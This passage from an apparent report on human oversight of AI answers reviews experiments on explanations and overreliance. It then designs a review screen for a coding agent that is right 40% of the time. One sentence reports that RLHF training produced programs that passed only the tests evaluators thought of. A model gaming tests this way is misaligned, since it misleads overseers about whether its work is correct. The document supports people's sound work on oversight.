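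Experiments support this distinction. The maze studies found that explanations reduce overreliance when checking them takes less work than solving the problem. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two further experiments with tasks that people can check, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full ones reduced it more, so there is little reason to hide part of an explanation that people can check.

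The rule should specify the check in advance, because an overseer who has just read a persuasive argument may feel that she has already checked it. Running tests the system has not seen would qualify, as would finding the relevant sentence in a cited document, but rereading the rationale would not. The quality of the check also matters, since training in the RLHF study produced programs that passed the tests evaluators thought of. If 20% of wrong answers passed the check instead of 1%, the overseer would accept 12 wrong answers along with the 36 right ones, and only 75% of accepted answers would be right.

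Some good evidence never appears in a rationale. A doctor may know that a patient has an allergy that is missing from the records the system used. The rule can let her reject any answer if she names a fact like this that a colleague can confirm. The rule also needs regular revision because track records go out of date.

### A screen for a system that is right 40% of the time

Suppose an engineer reviews code from an agent that gets 40% of a certain type of task right, and her threshold for accepting code is 50%.

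Before the code appears, the screen shows the count "Of the last 50 tasks of this type, 20 were right and 30 were wrong", the date of the latest recheck and the most common cause of failure. The reviewer then estimates how likely the code is to be right. Next, the screen shows the code and the results of tests that the agent has not seen. The agent's written rationale stays hidden unless she clicks to open it. The "redo" option is selected by default, and she can choose "accept" only if the code passes the tests. The count and her estimate remain next to the buttons. Each week, the screen adds the results of rechecking a random sample of code, including code she rejected.

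| Part of the screen | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Count of right and wrong answers | Accuracy figures change what people accept, but the experiments did not show a low figure beside a fluent written rationale |
| Estimate before the code appears | Judging first has reduced overreliance in some experiments, and related designs have failed in others; nobody in them made an estimate from a track record |
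| Test results in full view | Explanations that people could check easily reduced overreliance in several experiments |
| Rationale behind a click | Only a calculation, which assumes that the medical students' results carry over |
| "Redo" as the default | Indirect, from other simple rules that did better than people's own judgment |
| Results of random rechecks | Feedback let people use an advisor's record even when the advisor argued persuasively, but they got it after every answer rather than weekly |

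The screen leaves out two of the remedies above. It omits a dissenting argument because that is most useful to someone who would otherwise accept the answer, and here the default is already to reject it. It also omits supporting explanations at moments of low trust, because they would encourage users to trust the system despite its poor track record.

Whether the system is worth using then depends on how long the tests take. If the check works as well as the rigorous one in the table, 100 answers yield 36 pieces of good code. Suppose each piece would have taken the engineer an hour to write. At 10 minutes per answer, she spends about 17 hours checking to save 36 hours of writing. At 25 minutes per answer, she spends nearly 42 hours checking and would do better to write the code herself.
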